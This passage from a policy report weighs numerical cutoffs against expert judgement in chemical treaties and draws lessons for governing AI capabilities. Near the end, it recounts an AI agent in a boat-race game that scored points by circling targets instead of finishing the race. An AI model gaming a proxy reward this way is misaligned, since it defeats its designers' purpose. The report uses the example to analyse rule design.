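Experts who knew the ratio would presumably become more cautious as it rose. If they struck off only half of the harmless substances but just 1% of the hazardous ones, their reviews could be worth paying for up to a ratio of 275. The treaty's instructions about the two errors therefore matter. A committee that thinks its job is to decide whether a substance is *probably* hazardous will use a 50% threshold, whatever M and F are.

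Reviewing the 9,415 substances that the loose cutoff does not flag is much less worthwhile, because only ten of them are hazards. At a ratio of 20, even perfect experts would save only 200F, so each review would have to cost less than about 2% of a wrongful listing to be justified. Reviewing one of these substances makes sense only when there is a particular reason to suspect it, such as its discovery in seabirds.

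### A simple rule against a complex standard

Kaplow objects that the usual argument that rules are over-inclusive and under-inclusive compares a simple rule with a complex standard. Suppose some discharges of a substance do harm and others don't. A rule that prohibits them all is over-inclusive, and a rule that permits them all is under-inclusive, while an adjudicator applying a standard could penalize only the harmful ones. But if some fact separates harmful discharges from harmless ones, a drafter could have put that fact in the rule. An adjudicator who ignored that fact would make the same errors as the simple prohibition.

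In the 10,000-substance example, the experts were more accurate than the loose cutoff partly because they could look at more than one measurement, but drafters could add a measurement too. Suppose they require a second laboratory test, with a pass mark fixed in advance, for each of the 585 flagged substances, and the test clears 80% of the harmless ones and 10% of the hazardous ones. This leaves 99 wrongful entries and 19 missed hazards, which cost 479F at a ratio of 20. That is far better than the loose cutoff alone and a little worse than the experts, whose errors cost 430F. The two-test rule is still the best of the three if the test's cost is modest and is below that of a review by more than about 8% of F per substance.

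Kaplow's objection doesn't show that anyone can write a test in advance that separates the bad cases from the good ones. For some hazards nobody can, and experts notice the difference only when they read the dossier.

 

### Where the half-life figures came from

An expert group drew up the Stockholm Convention's screening criteria in the late 1990s. The group's figures closely resemble those in a 1995 Canadian proposal, which was based on the properties of several compounds that were all later added to the treaty's list. *Considerations of temperature in the context of the persistence classification* traces the idea of a half-life criterion further back, to American and Canadian efforts to clean up the Great Lakes. The two governments defined a persistent toxic substance as one with a half-life in water of more than eight weeks, which is almost the same as the two-month cutoff in the Convention's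 Annex D.

A cutoff fitted to notorious pollutants will catch those pollutants, but this shows little about how many harmless chemicals also exceed it, and the cutoff may not suit other kinds of chemicals. Modern pesticides, for example, differ from the chlorinated compounds on the original list in their structures and in their combinations of half-lives in soil, water and air. The fit is imperfect even among older chemicals. Blepp and colleagues compared listed chemicals and candidates with the Annex D thresholds and found that pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, did not meet the full set, although the substance it turns into in the environment did.

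The Canadian proposal called for expert opinion and weight of evidence in applying its numerical cutoffs, particularly for substances close to them.

### Pesticide cutoffs in the European Union

The European Union uses the same numerical cutoffs in REACH, its general law on industrial chemicals, and in its pesticide regulation. Under both, a substance counts as persistent if its half-life exceeds 40 days in fresh water or 120 days in soil, and as bioaccumulative if its bioconcentration factor exceeds 2,000. Under REACH, assessors then weigh all the available evidence. The pesticide regulation has no such step, and a pesticide that meets the cutoffs for persistence, bioaccumulation and toxicity cannot get authorization.

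Critics of the pesticide regulation argue that its cutoffs produce false positives and false negatives. Their clearest example is the toxicity cutoff, which classifies a pesticide as toxic if aquatic organisms suffer long-term effects at concentrations below 0.01 milligrams per litre. But pesticides are designed to be toxic, and farmers apply the more potent ones in smaller amounts. A fixed concentration may therefore rule out a potent product that farmers use by the gram while allowing a weaker one that they use by the kilogram.

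The tests for persistence and bioaccumulation have similar gaps. The standard surface water test leaves out sunlight and sediment, so a pesticide that disappears quickly from a real pond can look persistent in the laboratory. Laboratory results for soil account for only 20 to 30% of the variation in how quickly pesticides disappear from fields. Animals break down pyrethroid insecticides, although the high solubility of these chemicals in oil would suggest that they build up.

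These are good reasons to expect errors, but the critics don't count how many harmless pesticides the cutoffs have excluded. Some of their remedies would make the rule more detailed rather than replace it. For instance, they recommend taking the geometric mean of several half-lives and correcting field results to a standard temperature, and drafters could specify both in advance.

When a rule doesn't specify how to calculate a half-life, the choice of method can matter more than the cutoff itself. Germany's registration process had assessed at least five laboratory half-lives in soil for each of 64 pesticides. If assessors correct each half-life to 20°C and take the geometric mean, 39% of the pesticides exceed the 120-day cutoff and count as persistent. If they correct to 12°C instead, 53% do. If they also use the longest half-life rather than the mean, 73% do. About 22 of the 64 pesticides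 therefore change category between the first method and the last, with the same cutoff.

The temperature effect is easy to reproduce. The European Food Safety Authority recommends assuming that a half-life in soil grows by a factor of 2.58 for every 10 degrees of cooling. Over 8 degrees, the factor is 2.58 to the power of 0.8, or about 2.1, so a half-life of 60 days at 20°C becomes 128 days at 12°C and exceeds the 120-day cutoff. On Kaplow's definition, a 120-day cutoff with no stated temperature is partly a standard, because someone has to choose the temperature when assessing a pesticide.

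### Hazards that the usual numbers miss

The industrial chemical bis(4-chlorophenyl) sulphone (BCPS) barely accumulates in fish. Its bioconcentration factor is 82, about one sixtieth of the European Union's 5,000 threshold for "very bioaccumulative", and its log Kow is 3.9. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) nevertheless identified it as very persistent and very bioaccumulative in 2023. ECHA's *Weight-of-evidence in PBT assessment* (2023), a collection of such cases, gives the grounds. Researchers had found BCPS in people and wildlife at several levels of the food chain. Concentrations were higher in guillemots, cormorants and seals than in the fish they eat. In rats, it collected in fatty tissue and had a half-life of 12 days.

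Fish can lose a chemical through their gills that an animal with lungs retains, so low accumulation in fish may not predict low accumulation in a seal. In the agency's collection, fish studies found little accumulation of perfluoroheptanoic acid, a fluorinated chemical, but its half-life in the human body can reach 3.3 years. Pyrene, a component of coal tar, has a bioconcentration factor below 2,000 in fish and above 5,000 in molluscs and crustaceans.

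The BCPS case is strong evidence against relying on a single test in fish, but weaker evidence for relying on experts. BCPS met a screening test for air-breathing animals, which requires a log Kow above 2 and a log Koa above 5 (log Koa compares a chemical's concentration in an oily alcohol with its concentration in air). A more detailed rule that included this test would have flagged BCPS for a closer look, though presumably along with many harmless chemicals.

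The agency's collection also contains only substances that experts identified as hazardous, so it cannot show how many hazardous substances experts have cleared, or how many of their positive findings are wrong. Calling BCPS a miss for the fish test assumes that the experts were right about it.

Weight of evidence has a clear advantage when no single piece of evidence is sufficient. *A weight-of-evidence approach to assess chemicals* examines a group of phenolic benzotriazoles that lacked crucial standard data. No single source justified calling them very persistent, but all the sources supported that conclusion, and the assessment concluded that the combined evidence was sufficient.

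Two findings can together justify listing a substance when neither would alone. In the 10,000-substance example, each substance starts with a 1% chance of being hazardous. If a certain finding is four times as likely for a hazardous substance as for a harmless one, it raises that chance to 3.9%, which is still below the 4.8% needed for listing at an error-cost ratio of 20. A second, independent finding of the same strength raises it to 13.9%, so the substance belongs on the list. Two separate cutoffs that each required strong evidence of one kind would have missed it.

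The benzotriazole assessment depends on treating its sources as independent of each other. If the second finding came from a computer model built on the same data as the first, it would add nothing, and the chance would stay at 3.9%. Experts who count overlapping evidence twice will list too much, even though their reasoning will look thorough.

### Screening whole inventories

Computers can apply cutoffs to far more chemicals than any committee could study. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Screening new persistent and bioaccumulative organics in China's inventory of industrial chemicals*, estimated persistence, bioaccumulation and long-range transport for 14,938 organic chemicals from their structures. Strempel and colleagues (2012), in *Screening for PBT chemicals among the “existing” and “new” chemicals*, screened the European market, where tens of thousands of chemicals need assessment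 and measurements are scarce. (PBT stands for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic.)

*Application of Deep Learning to Predict the Persistence, Bioaccumulation, and Toxicity* combined 2,785 potential PBT chemicals flagged by an earlier screen with 317 that experts had verified on official lists, and used both groups to train a model to recognize hazardous chemicals. Experts have never examined most of the flagged chemicals, so these counts do not show that nearly nine in ten flags were false. But about 90% of the model's positive examples came from the screen, so a model that matched them perfectly would also reproduce the screen's mistakes.

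ChemSec, an environmental organization that publishes a list of chemicals it wants industry to replace, followed up some of these flags. According to ChemSec's *Persistent, Bioaccumulative and Toxic chemicals*, the 2019 update of its list began with 64 candidates from the Strempel list and 18 from elsewhere. ChemSec narrowed these 82 in several steps to the 18 most likely to qualify, then assessed those in detail. The 22% that remained is similar to the 15% in the invented example, but it is only a rough hint about false positives, since a chemical dropped from a shortlist may still be hazardous.

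Missed hazards are even harder to count, because few people go back to chemicals that scored low. The misses may not be random. *In Silico Screening-Level Prioritization of 8468 Chemicals Produced in OECD Countries* notes that EPI Suite, a widely used program for estimating chemical properties, tends to underestimate the half-lives of persistent chemicals. This error pushes the chemicals that a treaty is meant to catch below the cutoff. Drafters who know the size of the bias can lower the cutoff for estimated half-lives to compensate. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, warns more generally that scores from its *Screening Tool* can neither establish nor rule out a concern, and that expert judgement has to follow.

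### How much experts disagree

Experts can't weigh a study until they have decided whether to trust it. Kase, Korkaric and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria for Reporting and Evaluating ecotoxicity Data (CRED)*, tested how well experts agree on this. They gave eight studies of how chemicals affect aquatic life to 75 risk assessors from regulators, consultancies and industry in 12 countries, most with more than five years' experience. In the first round, the assessors used the Klimisch method, a short set of categories that many regulators rely on. In the second, each assessor evaluated studies they had not seen before, using a longer checklist that Kase and colleagues had designed.

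Using the Klimisch method, the assessors split almost evenly on whether three of the eight studies were reliable enough for regulatory use, with 57%, 40% and 45% saying they were. Whether the evidence from such a study counted could depend on who assessed it.

Kase and colleagues also calculated a consistency score, which is 100% if everyone chooses the same category and zero if the votes divide equally among the three main ones. The average was 45% with the Klimisch method and 56% with the checklist. These scores correspond to the most popular category receiving about 63% and 71% of the votes. The improvement was only a trend, with scores rising for five studies and falling for three, and the checklist's designers tested it themselves.

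In one study that assessors disagreed about, researchers exposed algae to more insecticide than water can dissolve. Only one of the 17 assessors who used the Klimisch method noticed, and that assessor still accepted the study. Of the ten assessors who used the checklist, six rejected the study, and nearly all of those six cited the excess insecticide.

Two other studies reported the same zebrafish experiment, one as an industry laboratory report and the other as a journal article. Assessors using the Klimisch method rated the industry report as more reliable, and all nine who judged it accepted it. With the checklist, 12 of 19 assessors rejected the report, and it and the article received similar ratings. A committee vote can overrule one careless member, but it does not correct an error that most members share, such as trusting a report because of its format.

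If experts' errors are independent, however, voting helps a great deal. A majority vote of eleven experts who are each right 65% of the time will be right about 85% of the time. The rate at which individual experts disagree therefore overstates how unreliable a committee is, provided its members don't all learn from the same sources or defer to the same colleague.

The checklist made the assessment somewhat more rule-like by fixing in advance what the assessors had to look at, but they still had to judge whether to accept each study. Some assessors rejected a study that met 90% of the criteria, and others accepted one that met 47%. The participants opposed making any criterion decisive, because a flaw that ruins one experiment may be harmless in another.

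### Testing cutoffs and experts on the same cases

For chemicals, experts have caught hazards that simple cutoffs missed, and there are good reasons to think they can also clear substances that cutoffs wrongly flag. Whether experts make fewer errors overall is unknown, because classifications are usually checked against another expert judgement. A fair test would use both methods to classify the same substances before their hazards were known, then compare the results with later evidence.

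Drug regulators usually require a two-year study in rats to find out whether a new medicine might cause cancer. In an international project, regulators and companies examined how well a weight-of-evidence assessment could predict the results of these studies and how much the studies added. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments*, a commentary by industry members of the working group, reports that the data supported a new option for companies to submit such an assessment instead of running the rat study in certain cases.

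The rat study gave the project results to check against within a few years, though these too are a proxy for cancer in people. The effects of persistent pollutants may take decades to appear, so the members of a committee that cleared one by mistake might retire before anyone discovered the error.

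## Which form better withstands lobbying, discretion and delay?

This report has so far assumed that drafters and experts make only honest mistakes. But producers have money at stake in where the line falls, and some will try to move it. When a regulatory decision is bent towards the interests of those it regulates, this is called capture, and people often claim that rules resist it better than standards do. A committee that gives in to a producer can call the result expert judgement if it is deciding whether a chemical is "sufficiently persistent", but would find its concession much harder to hide if it had to compare the chemical's half-life with two months.

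This argument covers only the committee's part in a listing. Producers can also lobby the drafters before they set a numerical criterion, and they can lobby the governments that vote on the committee's recommendation.

### Lobbying over the number

In September 2011, the American Chemistry Council (ACC), the trade association of the large American chemical companies, proposed to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a scoring system for choosing which chemicals to review first. The ACC announced the system the day before EPA held a public meeting on the subject. *ACC Proposes New System to Prioritize Chemicals for Review* (2011) mentions that ACC representatives had already discussed it with EPA officials.

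Under the system, a chemical counted as non-persistent if its half-life in water, soil or sediment was under 180 days, and as bioaccumulative only if its bioconcentration or bioaccumulation factor in fish exceeded 5,000.

The American Chemistry Council (ACC) argued for cutoffs much as others argue for rules. It wanted EPA to apply the same published criteria to all chemicals so that anyone could follow the ranking, and it warned that EPA might otherwise waste time on chemicals that were already well understood or posed little risk. *ACC Comments on EPA Proposed Rule for Prioritization under Lautenberg Act* (2017) reproduces the 2011 documents, which call "established cutoffs" a critical element of any such system and base the persistence criteria on "recent expert consensus". The system only decided which chemicals needed a closer look. It also ranked a chemical's hazard as high if there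 was too little information to classify it, and a lobby that only wanted fewer reviews would be unlikely to ask for that.

Richard Denison, a scientist at the American campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, welcomed that feature but objected to the numbers. In *Expansion of my critique of the ACC tool's persistence and bioaccumulation criteria* (2011), he compared them with those of several regulators.

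| Criterion | Half-life in water above | Factor in fish above |
|---|---|---|
| ACC proposal | 180 days | 5,000 |
| EPA, new chemicals: testing and controls | 60 days | 1,000 |
| EPA, new chemicals: presumptive ban | 180 days | 5,000 |
| European Union: persistent, bioaccumulative | 40 days | 2,000 |
| European Union: very persistent, very bioaccumulative | 60 days | 5,000 |
| Stockholm Convention | 60 days | 5,000 |

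A chemical with a half-life of 100 days in water would be classified as very persistent in the European Union and would meet the Stockholm Convention's persistence test, but it would be classified as non-persistent under ACC's system.

Denison's comparison counts less against ACC outside water. ACC's figure for fish is the same as the Stockholm Convention's, and its 180 days is about the same as the convention's six months for soil and sediment, a figure Denison leaves out. His better point is that the convention's figures help governments decide whether to ban a chemical worldwide, whereas ACC's would determine which chemicals EPA examined further. A first screen should be looser than a test for a ban, because a false alarm leads only to an unneeded review, while a hazard that the screen misses may never be reviewed.

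Denison (2011), in *ACC's chemical prioritization tool*, also objected to the form of the test, arguing that persistence and bioaccumulation vary continuously and that a single cutoff discards most of this information. The system gave priority to data available for nearly all chemicals, so it measured build-up in the fat of aquatic animals and would have missed PFOA, which collects in blood. It also gave its top score for production volume only to chemicals made in quantities of at least 100 million pounds a year, 100 times EPA's threshold for high production. EPA later used graded scores. Its *TSCA Work Plan* (2016), which lists scores from 2012, gives the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane a combined score of 2 for persistence and bioaccumulation, while some other chemicals got a 1.

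The episode supports part of the claim about capture. Because ACC had to publish a number, a critic could compare it with everyone else's within a month, which would have been much harder with a phrase like "sufficiently persistent". But a number in the final text applies to every chemical that comes later. If 200 chemicals had half-lives in water between 60 and 180 days, an industry that got the cutoff raised from 60 to 180 would exclude all of them at once. Under a standard, it would have to win the argument up to 200 times. A rule also gives the industry's opponents only one dispute to follow, but if they lose it, they may not get another chance. Under the Stockholm Convention, a single government could block a correction.

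This does not show that industry always wants rules. In its 2017 comments, ACC also asked EPA to write the "weight of the scientific evidence" into its regulation, and proposed defining this as a systematic review that follows a protocol fixed beforehand. Presumably a trade association's views on cutoffs depend a good deal on where the cutoffs are set.

### Pressure on the committee

Once the threshold is fixed, a producer who wants a different result has to argue about how the measurement is done. There is much to dispute, since in the German pesticide data the choice of temperature and averaging method decided whether 39% or 73% of the products counted as persistent.

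Schäffer, Fenner and colleagues (2022), in *To be or not to be degraded*, describe other choices of this kind. European pesticide regulators classify etoxazole as non-persistent, but up to 23% of the applied amount turns into a substance that breaks down more slowly. Under the rules for industrial chemicals, that substance would make etoxazole count as persistent. Some residues also bind so tightly to soil that chemists can't extract them. Pesticide regulators treat these residues as degraded, while regulators of industrial chemicals treat part of them as able to escape again.

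There is no evidence that lobbying produced these differences. But a producer who persuaded a regulator to count bound residues as degraded would shorten a chemical's reported half-life without changing the cutoff, and few outsiders would notice. A cutoff exposes favouritism only to the extent that the treaty also specifies how to measure the property the cutoff applies to.

A committee applying a standard also has some protection against lobbying. The Stockholm Convention's review committee has 31 experts drawn from five regional groups (Guardans 2024, *Global monitoring of persistent organic pollutants (POPs) in biota, water and sediments*). If all of them vote, a recommendation needs 21 votes, so a producer has to win over at least eleven members to stop it. However, governments choose the members, and a few governments with the same industry at home could supply many of those votes.

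### Products designed to fall below the line

A producer can also avoid a cutoff by changing the product. If its chemical has a half-life of 61 days in water, it can look for a related chemical with a half-life of 59 days, just under the Stockholm Convention's limit. The switch would avoid limb (i) of the persistence test with almost no environmental gain, since 1.6% of the first chemical would remain after a year, compared with 1.4% of the second.

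Sometimes this kind of redesign is what the drafters wanted. Replacing a chemical that lasts for years with one that lasts for 50 days is useful, whatever the producer's motive. Redesign is a problem when the cheapest way to get below the threshold is a tiny change, or one that improves the test result without making the chemical safer. An AI developer could similarly stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations.

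List entries also have cutoffs. The committee's screening decision on medium-chain chlorinated paraffins covers molecules with 14 to 17 carbon atoms and at least 45% chlorine by weight, so a product with 44% falls outside it. Governments listed the short-chain paraffins in 2017 and the medium-chain ones in 2025. They listed PFOA in 2019 and several of its longer relatives in 2025. We would expect this order if producers moved from each listed chemical to its nearest unlisted relative, though the dates alone don't show that anyone did so to escape the treaty.

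A standard makes it riskier for a producer to aim just below a numerical threshold. The committee can find a substance with a half-life of 59 days "otherwise sufficiently persistent", particularly if it suspects the producer was aiming for 59. Producers who had no such intention face the same uncertainty.

### Large firms that move before the regulator does

A standard gives large firms a different opportunity to influence what the regulator requires. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, model a regulator who doesn't know what it would cost a firm to comply. Under a rule, the regulator sets the requirement before the firm acts, whereas under a standard the regulator sets it after seeing what the firm does. The firm's choice may reveal its costs, which helps the regulator, but a large firm knows this and may act to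 influence the requirement.

Suppose there is one firm, and a safety measure that is worth $75 million to the public. The measure costs the firm either $10 million or $100 million, with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. The regulator would like the firm to adopt the measure if it is cheap and not if it is expensive. If the firm has to change course after the regulator decides, it pays an adjustment cost on top. (The ratios of benefit to cost come from the paper, but the dollar amounts, the even odds and the adjustment costs below are invented.)

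A rule that requires the measure costs the firm $55 million on average, so its expected net benefit is $20 million.

Now suppose the regulator uses a standard and the adjustment cost is $70 million. The firm does nothing. By the time the regulator decides, even a low-cost firm would have to spend $80 million to comply, which is more than the measure is worth. The regulator therefore drops the matter, as the firm knew it would, and the public gets nothing, so the rule is better by $20 million.

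If the adjustment cost is $15 million, a firm can no longer avoid the measure by doing nothing, because the regulator would order it late for an expected net benefit of $5 million. Both kinds of firm therefore adopt the measure at the start. The regulator then sets a lax requirement and lets the firm decide whether to keep the measure. A high-cost firm pays $15 million to drop it and escapes a long-term cost of $100 million. A low-cost firm keeps it, because dropping it would save only $10 million. The public gains $65 million net of the firm's costs if the firm is low-cost, and the firm wastes $15 million if it is high-cost. The two cases are equally likely, so the standard has an expected benefit of $25 million, which is $5 million more than the rule's, even though the firm acts strategically throughout.

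With these numbers, the standard is better when the adjustment cost is between $10 million and $25 million, and the rule is better when it is above $65 million. At other adjustment costs the two do equally well, provided the firm and the regulator settle on the better outcome when more than one is stable. In general, Kotowski and colleagues find that with a single large firm, a rule is better when adjustment costs are high and the firm probably has low compliance costs, while a standard is better when adjustment costs are intermediate.

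The result changes when there are many small firms, because none of them can sway the regulator by holding back. Low-cost firms may then adopt the measure while high-cost firms wait, and the regulator can infer from the share that adopt how expensive the measure is for the industry. In one of the paper's examples, scaled to the same units, the measure is worth $50 million per firm, the adjustment cost is $5 million, and the regulator has no idea what share of firms have low costs. The best rule requires nothing and so gains nothing, while the standard gains about $7.6 million per firm. The gain is larger when the regulator knows less beforehand. But if the adjustment cost is higher than a low-cost firm's cost of compliance, the rule does at least as well as the standard.

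The regulator in this model pursues the public benefit, makes no errors and enforces perfectly, yet a large firm can still get its way under a standard by making the strict requirement too expensive to impose later. This problem is different from capture, so even an incorruptible committee would face it. The model leaves out how firms avoid rules, as with the 59-day chemical, so it can't show which form firms would game more overall.

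It fits a listing treaty only loosely. The persistence test in Annex D doesn't depend on what a ban would cost, so a producer can't influence the result by building a factory. Costs are considered later, when the committee compares control measures and governments negotiate exemptions. A producer that has invested heavily can then plead high adjustment costs, whether the listing criterion was a rule or a standard. For example, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that in 2025 governments reopened the entry for UV-328, a plastic additive listed only two years earlier, to add an exemption for sealant tape and adhesives in aircraft. They had never reopened an entry in this way before, and many delegates insisted that it must not become a precedent.

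Only a few developers build the most capable AI systems, so the model's single large firm may be a closer match for AI than its many small ones. If a developer has already sold a system to thousands of businesses, a committee may hesitate to list its capabilities. This favours settling the requirement before release, whether drafters do so with a cutoff or a committee does so with an early decision.

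### How long a listing takes

Delay can help a producer almost as much as a refusal to list its chemical, because sales continue in the meantime. Critics usually complain that standards invite delay because there is always another study to weigh. The Stockholm Convention's recent additions show where in the listing process the delays occurred.

| Chemical | Proposed | Passed screening | Committee recommended listing | Governments listed it |
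|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2006 | November 2006 | September 2016 | Spring 2017 |
| PFHxS (a fluorinated chemical) | 2017 | October 2017 | October 2019 | June 2022 |
| UV-328 | 2020 | January 2021 | September 2022 | May 2023 |
| Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2021 | January 2022 | October 2023 | Spring 2025 |
| Long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids | 2021 | January 2022 | October 2023 | Spring 2025 |
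| Chlorpyrifos | 2021 | January 2022 | September 2024 | Spring 2025 |

Screening against Annex D was the quickest stage in every case, and each chemical passed within about a year of its proposal. The record of the Stockholm Convention's *Chlorpyrifos* decision shows that the committee screened the last three chemicals at a single meeting. A stricter or simpler cutoff could have saved a few months at most.

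The delays came after screening. The committee then took two years and eight months to recommend chlorpyrifos, and nearly ten years to recommend the short-chain paraffins. Most of those ten years passed before it could agree on the risk profile, for which the treaty sets no numerical cutoff. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes the delay partly to the paraffins' wide use in industry. This suggests that economic interests slowed the review, though a widely used chemical also takes longer to study.

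Waiting for the conference added further delay, because it normally meets only every two years. For the medium-chain paraffins, the wait was about a year and a half after the committee finished its work. For PFHxS it was two years and eight months, partly because the pandemic postponed the conference.

The table includes only chemicals that governments eventually listed, so it omits those that nobody proposed and those whose proposals are still stalled. Guardans counts 22 chemicals or groups of chemicals that governments added between 2009 and 2023. Three more in 2025 bring the total to 25, or about one and a half a year.

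A treaty can limit delay by setting deadlines, without replacing judgement with a cutoff. For example, the US Congress set deadlines by law for EPA's chemical risk evaluations, and the implementing regulation (EPA 2017) allows three years for each, with an extension of up to six months. Every chemical in the table except the short-chain paraffins went from screening to recommendation in less time than that. A deadline pressures a committee to decide with whatever evidence it has, so the treaty has to specify which way to decide when the evidence is limited.

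### Paralysis by analysis

Schäffer and colleagues call it "paralysis by analysis" when regulators hold out for the certainty a scientist would want. They divide chemicals into those that clearly break down quickly, those that clearly don't, and a middle group whose half-lives depend on conditions such as how strongly the soil binds them. Better tests would help with the middle group but couldn't remove the variation, because the same chemical breaks down at different rates in different places. A committee that keeps asking for studies until the results agree may therefore never reach a decision.

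They would keep the cutoff. A committee only has to decide which side of it a chemical falls on, and it can do that with much less than a full account of how the chemical degrades. For the middle group, they want the committee to weigh the evidence and give the benefit of the doubt to health and the environment. This means treating a valid half-life above the cutoff as a strong sign of persistence, rather than averaging it with shorter ones.

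Careful review prevents wrongful listings, and impatient committees will ban useful chemicals, but each further round of review is worth less than the one before. Suppose there is an even chance that a chemical is hazardous, and that another year of study would clear 80% of harmless chemicals and no hazardous ones. Waiting a year then has a 40% chance of preventing a wrongful listing and a 50% chance of leaving a real hazard on the market. Waiting is worthwhile if a year of the hazard does less than 80% as much damage as a wrongful listing.

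If the study fails to clear the chemical, the chance that it is hazardous rises to 83%. A second study of the same quality would prevent a wrongful listing only 13% of the time and leave a hazard on the market for another year 83% of the time. The second study is worthwhile only if a year of the hazard does less than 16% as much damage as a wrongful listing. By the same reasoning, a tenth year of study would be very hard to justify unless somebody expected a much better study than the previous nine.

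These figures assume the studies are independent and nobody is trying to prolong the review. A producer who profits from each extra year has a reason to request another study whatever it is likely to show, and committee members can't easily tell such a request from honest doubt. Denison accused the chemical industry of proposing priority schemes that would slow EPA down while claiming to support a quick start. ACC thought the lack of fixed criteria wasted EPA's time. Both could be right, since a clear cutoff speeds up the decision about each chemical, but requiring complete data before anyone may apply the cutoff slows the process down.

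### Chrysotile asbestos

If vague criteria were the main cause of delay, a chemical that everyone agreed had met the criteria should be listed quickly. The Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals offers a test. Exporters need the importing country's informed consent before they ship a chemical listed in its Annex III, but listing isn't a ban, and a country that wants the chemical can keep buying it. As in the Stockholm Convention, an expert committee applies the criteria and the conference of the parties decides whether to list the chemical.

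Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a mineral fibre used in roofing, boards and pipes. Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances* reports the World Health Organization's position that chrysotile causes several cancers and that countries should ban it. The conference agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met the listing criteria, but it has still not listed the substance.

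The countries opposing the listing have changed. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam were among those that objected in June 2011. By 2019 there were ten opponents, led by Russia and no longer including Canada, according to the International Alliance of Trade Union Organisations "Chrysotile"'s *Rotterdam Convention Meeting Concludes in Favour of Chrysotile Asbestos* (2019). The alliance, which campaigns for the mineral, calls it "the safest commercial fibre" and stresses its usefulness in developing countries. Six parties opposed listing at the most recent conference, in spring 2025, and the conference put the matter on the agenda of its next meeting, in 2027, 21 years after governments agreed that chrysotile met the criteria.

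One objection is enough to block a listing, because the conference can add a chemical to Annex III only by consensus. Of the ten candidates before it in 2025, it listed two, the pesticide carbosulfan and certain formulations of the pesticide fenthion. Even the fenthion listing came ten years after governments agreed, in 2015, that it met the criteria. *Council Decision (EU) 2025/860* (2025) treats the finding that a chemical meets the criteria as a reason to support listing it, but several other governments evidently treat it as only the start of negotiations.

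Not all of this opposition is industry capture. A government that depends on a cheap pesticide may have a real grievance even if the manufacturer wrote the government's speech. Some developing countries worry that private certification schemes will refuse crops grown with a listed pesticide, turning a formal paperwork requirement into a ban in practice. Observers at the 2025 meeting replied that the main schemes already classed these chemicals as hazardous.

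Some governments did dispute that other chemicals met the criteria. Russia objected to chlorpyrifos on these grounds, as did four governments to the fungicide iprodione. A numerical cutoff might have ruled out this objection. But the argument over whether chrysotile met the criteria ended in 2006 and the veto remained, so at least some of these governments would probably have found another reason to object.

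Chlorpyrifos allows a closer comparison. At the joint meetings in Geneva in 2025, governments listed it for elimination under the Stockholm Convention but failed to list it under the Rotterdam Convention, which imposes much milder obligations. The comparison is imperfect because the treaties have different criteria and memberships. But the Stockholm Convention lets three quarters of the parties outvote the rest, lets a party opt out of a new listing, and offered many exemptions for chlorpyrifos. An objector there has less power to block a listing, and less need to, than under the Rotterdam Convention, where any party has a veto.

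In 2023, some governments tried to get around that veto by proposing a new annex for chemicals kept off the list for lack of consensus. The annex would have bound only the countries that ratified it, and the proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed. In 2025, Kazakhstan, which has repeatedly opposed listing chrysotile, proposed that the conference could treat an item as concluded and drop it from the agenda if three ordinary meetings failed to resolve it. This would have let countries that oppose the listing prevail by waiting, but Kazakhstan later withdrew the proposal.

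The delay over chrysotile therefore comes from the voting rule, so redrafting the listing criterion wouldn't shorten it. If a treaty on AI capabilities required consensus for each new entry, the home government of any leading developer could keep a capability off the schedule even after every expert had agreed that it met the criterion and it had passed any cutoff.

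## How well do numerical cutoffs track AI capabilities over time?

A committee applying a standard can use current science, while a number stays the same until somebody changes it. Kaplow thinks the usual view that standards therefore age better than rules overstates the difference, because drafters also choose how easy a rule is to revise. They can put a number in a treaty and require consensus to amend it, as the Stockholm Convention does with its half-lives, or let a technical body publish a new number every year. A number reviewed every year may be more up to date than a standard whose committee keeps following its old decisions.

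The law review article *Rules and Reversibility* uses a speed limit as its example. Suppose 60 miles per hour is right for nearly every car today, but engineers will soon make cars and roads safe at 80. Legislators could still set the limit at 60 and plan to raise it later. But someone has to remember to raise it, and judges won't help much because, as the article points out, they have little incentive when applying a precise rule to ask whether conditions still justify it. Fon and Parisi's *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* accordingly treats the risk of obsolescence as one factor that determines how specific a law should be.

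The speed limit is an easy case because legislators know whether it will have to go up or down. With AI, drafters don't know how fast a cutoff will go out of date, and they may not agree on whether to raise or lower it.

### When a proxy stops following its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* borrows the term "misspecification" from AI safety research to describe what happens when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. In a well-known example from AI safety, researchers at OpenAI wanted an AI agent to win a boat race in a video game, but rewarded it for scoring points. The agent learned to score more points by driving in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly, without ever finishing the course.

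A cutoff can be somewhat over-inclusive or under-inclusive without being misspecified. The article accepts that a speed limit of 55 is better than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and dangerously at 50. A cutoff becomes misspecified when the proxy drifts so far from the rule's purpose that the rule no longer serves that purpose. This can happen even if the rule's wording stays the same.

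The American government restricted supercomputer exports to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations the machine could perform per second (MTOPS), and had to keep changing the cutoff.

| Year | Cutoff in MTOPS | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | |
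| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| 2000 | 85,000, after two smaller increases that year | 6.9 times |

The cutoff rose by a factor of 436 in nine years, nearly doubling each year on average. Between revisions, American companies lost sales of computers that foreign customers could buy elsewhere.

Frequent revision might have been tolerable if the measure had stayed useful, but in the late 1990s people learned to link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Each machine could be well under the cutoff, so no cutoff for a single machine would have stopped anyone from getting that much computing power. The government still kept using MTOPS until 2006, and by the article's count, the controls were badly misspecified for nearly seven years.

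### Where the 10^26 line came from

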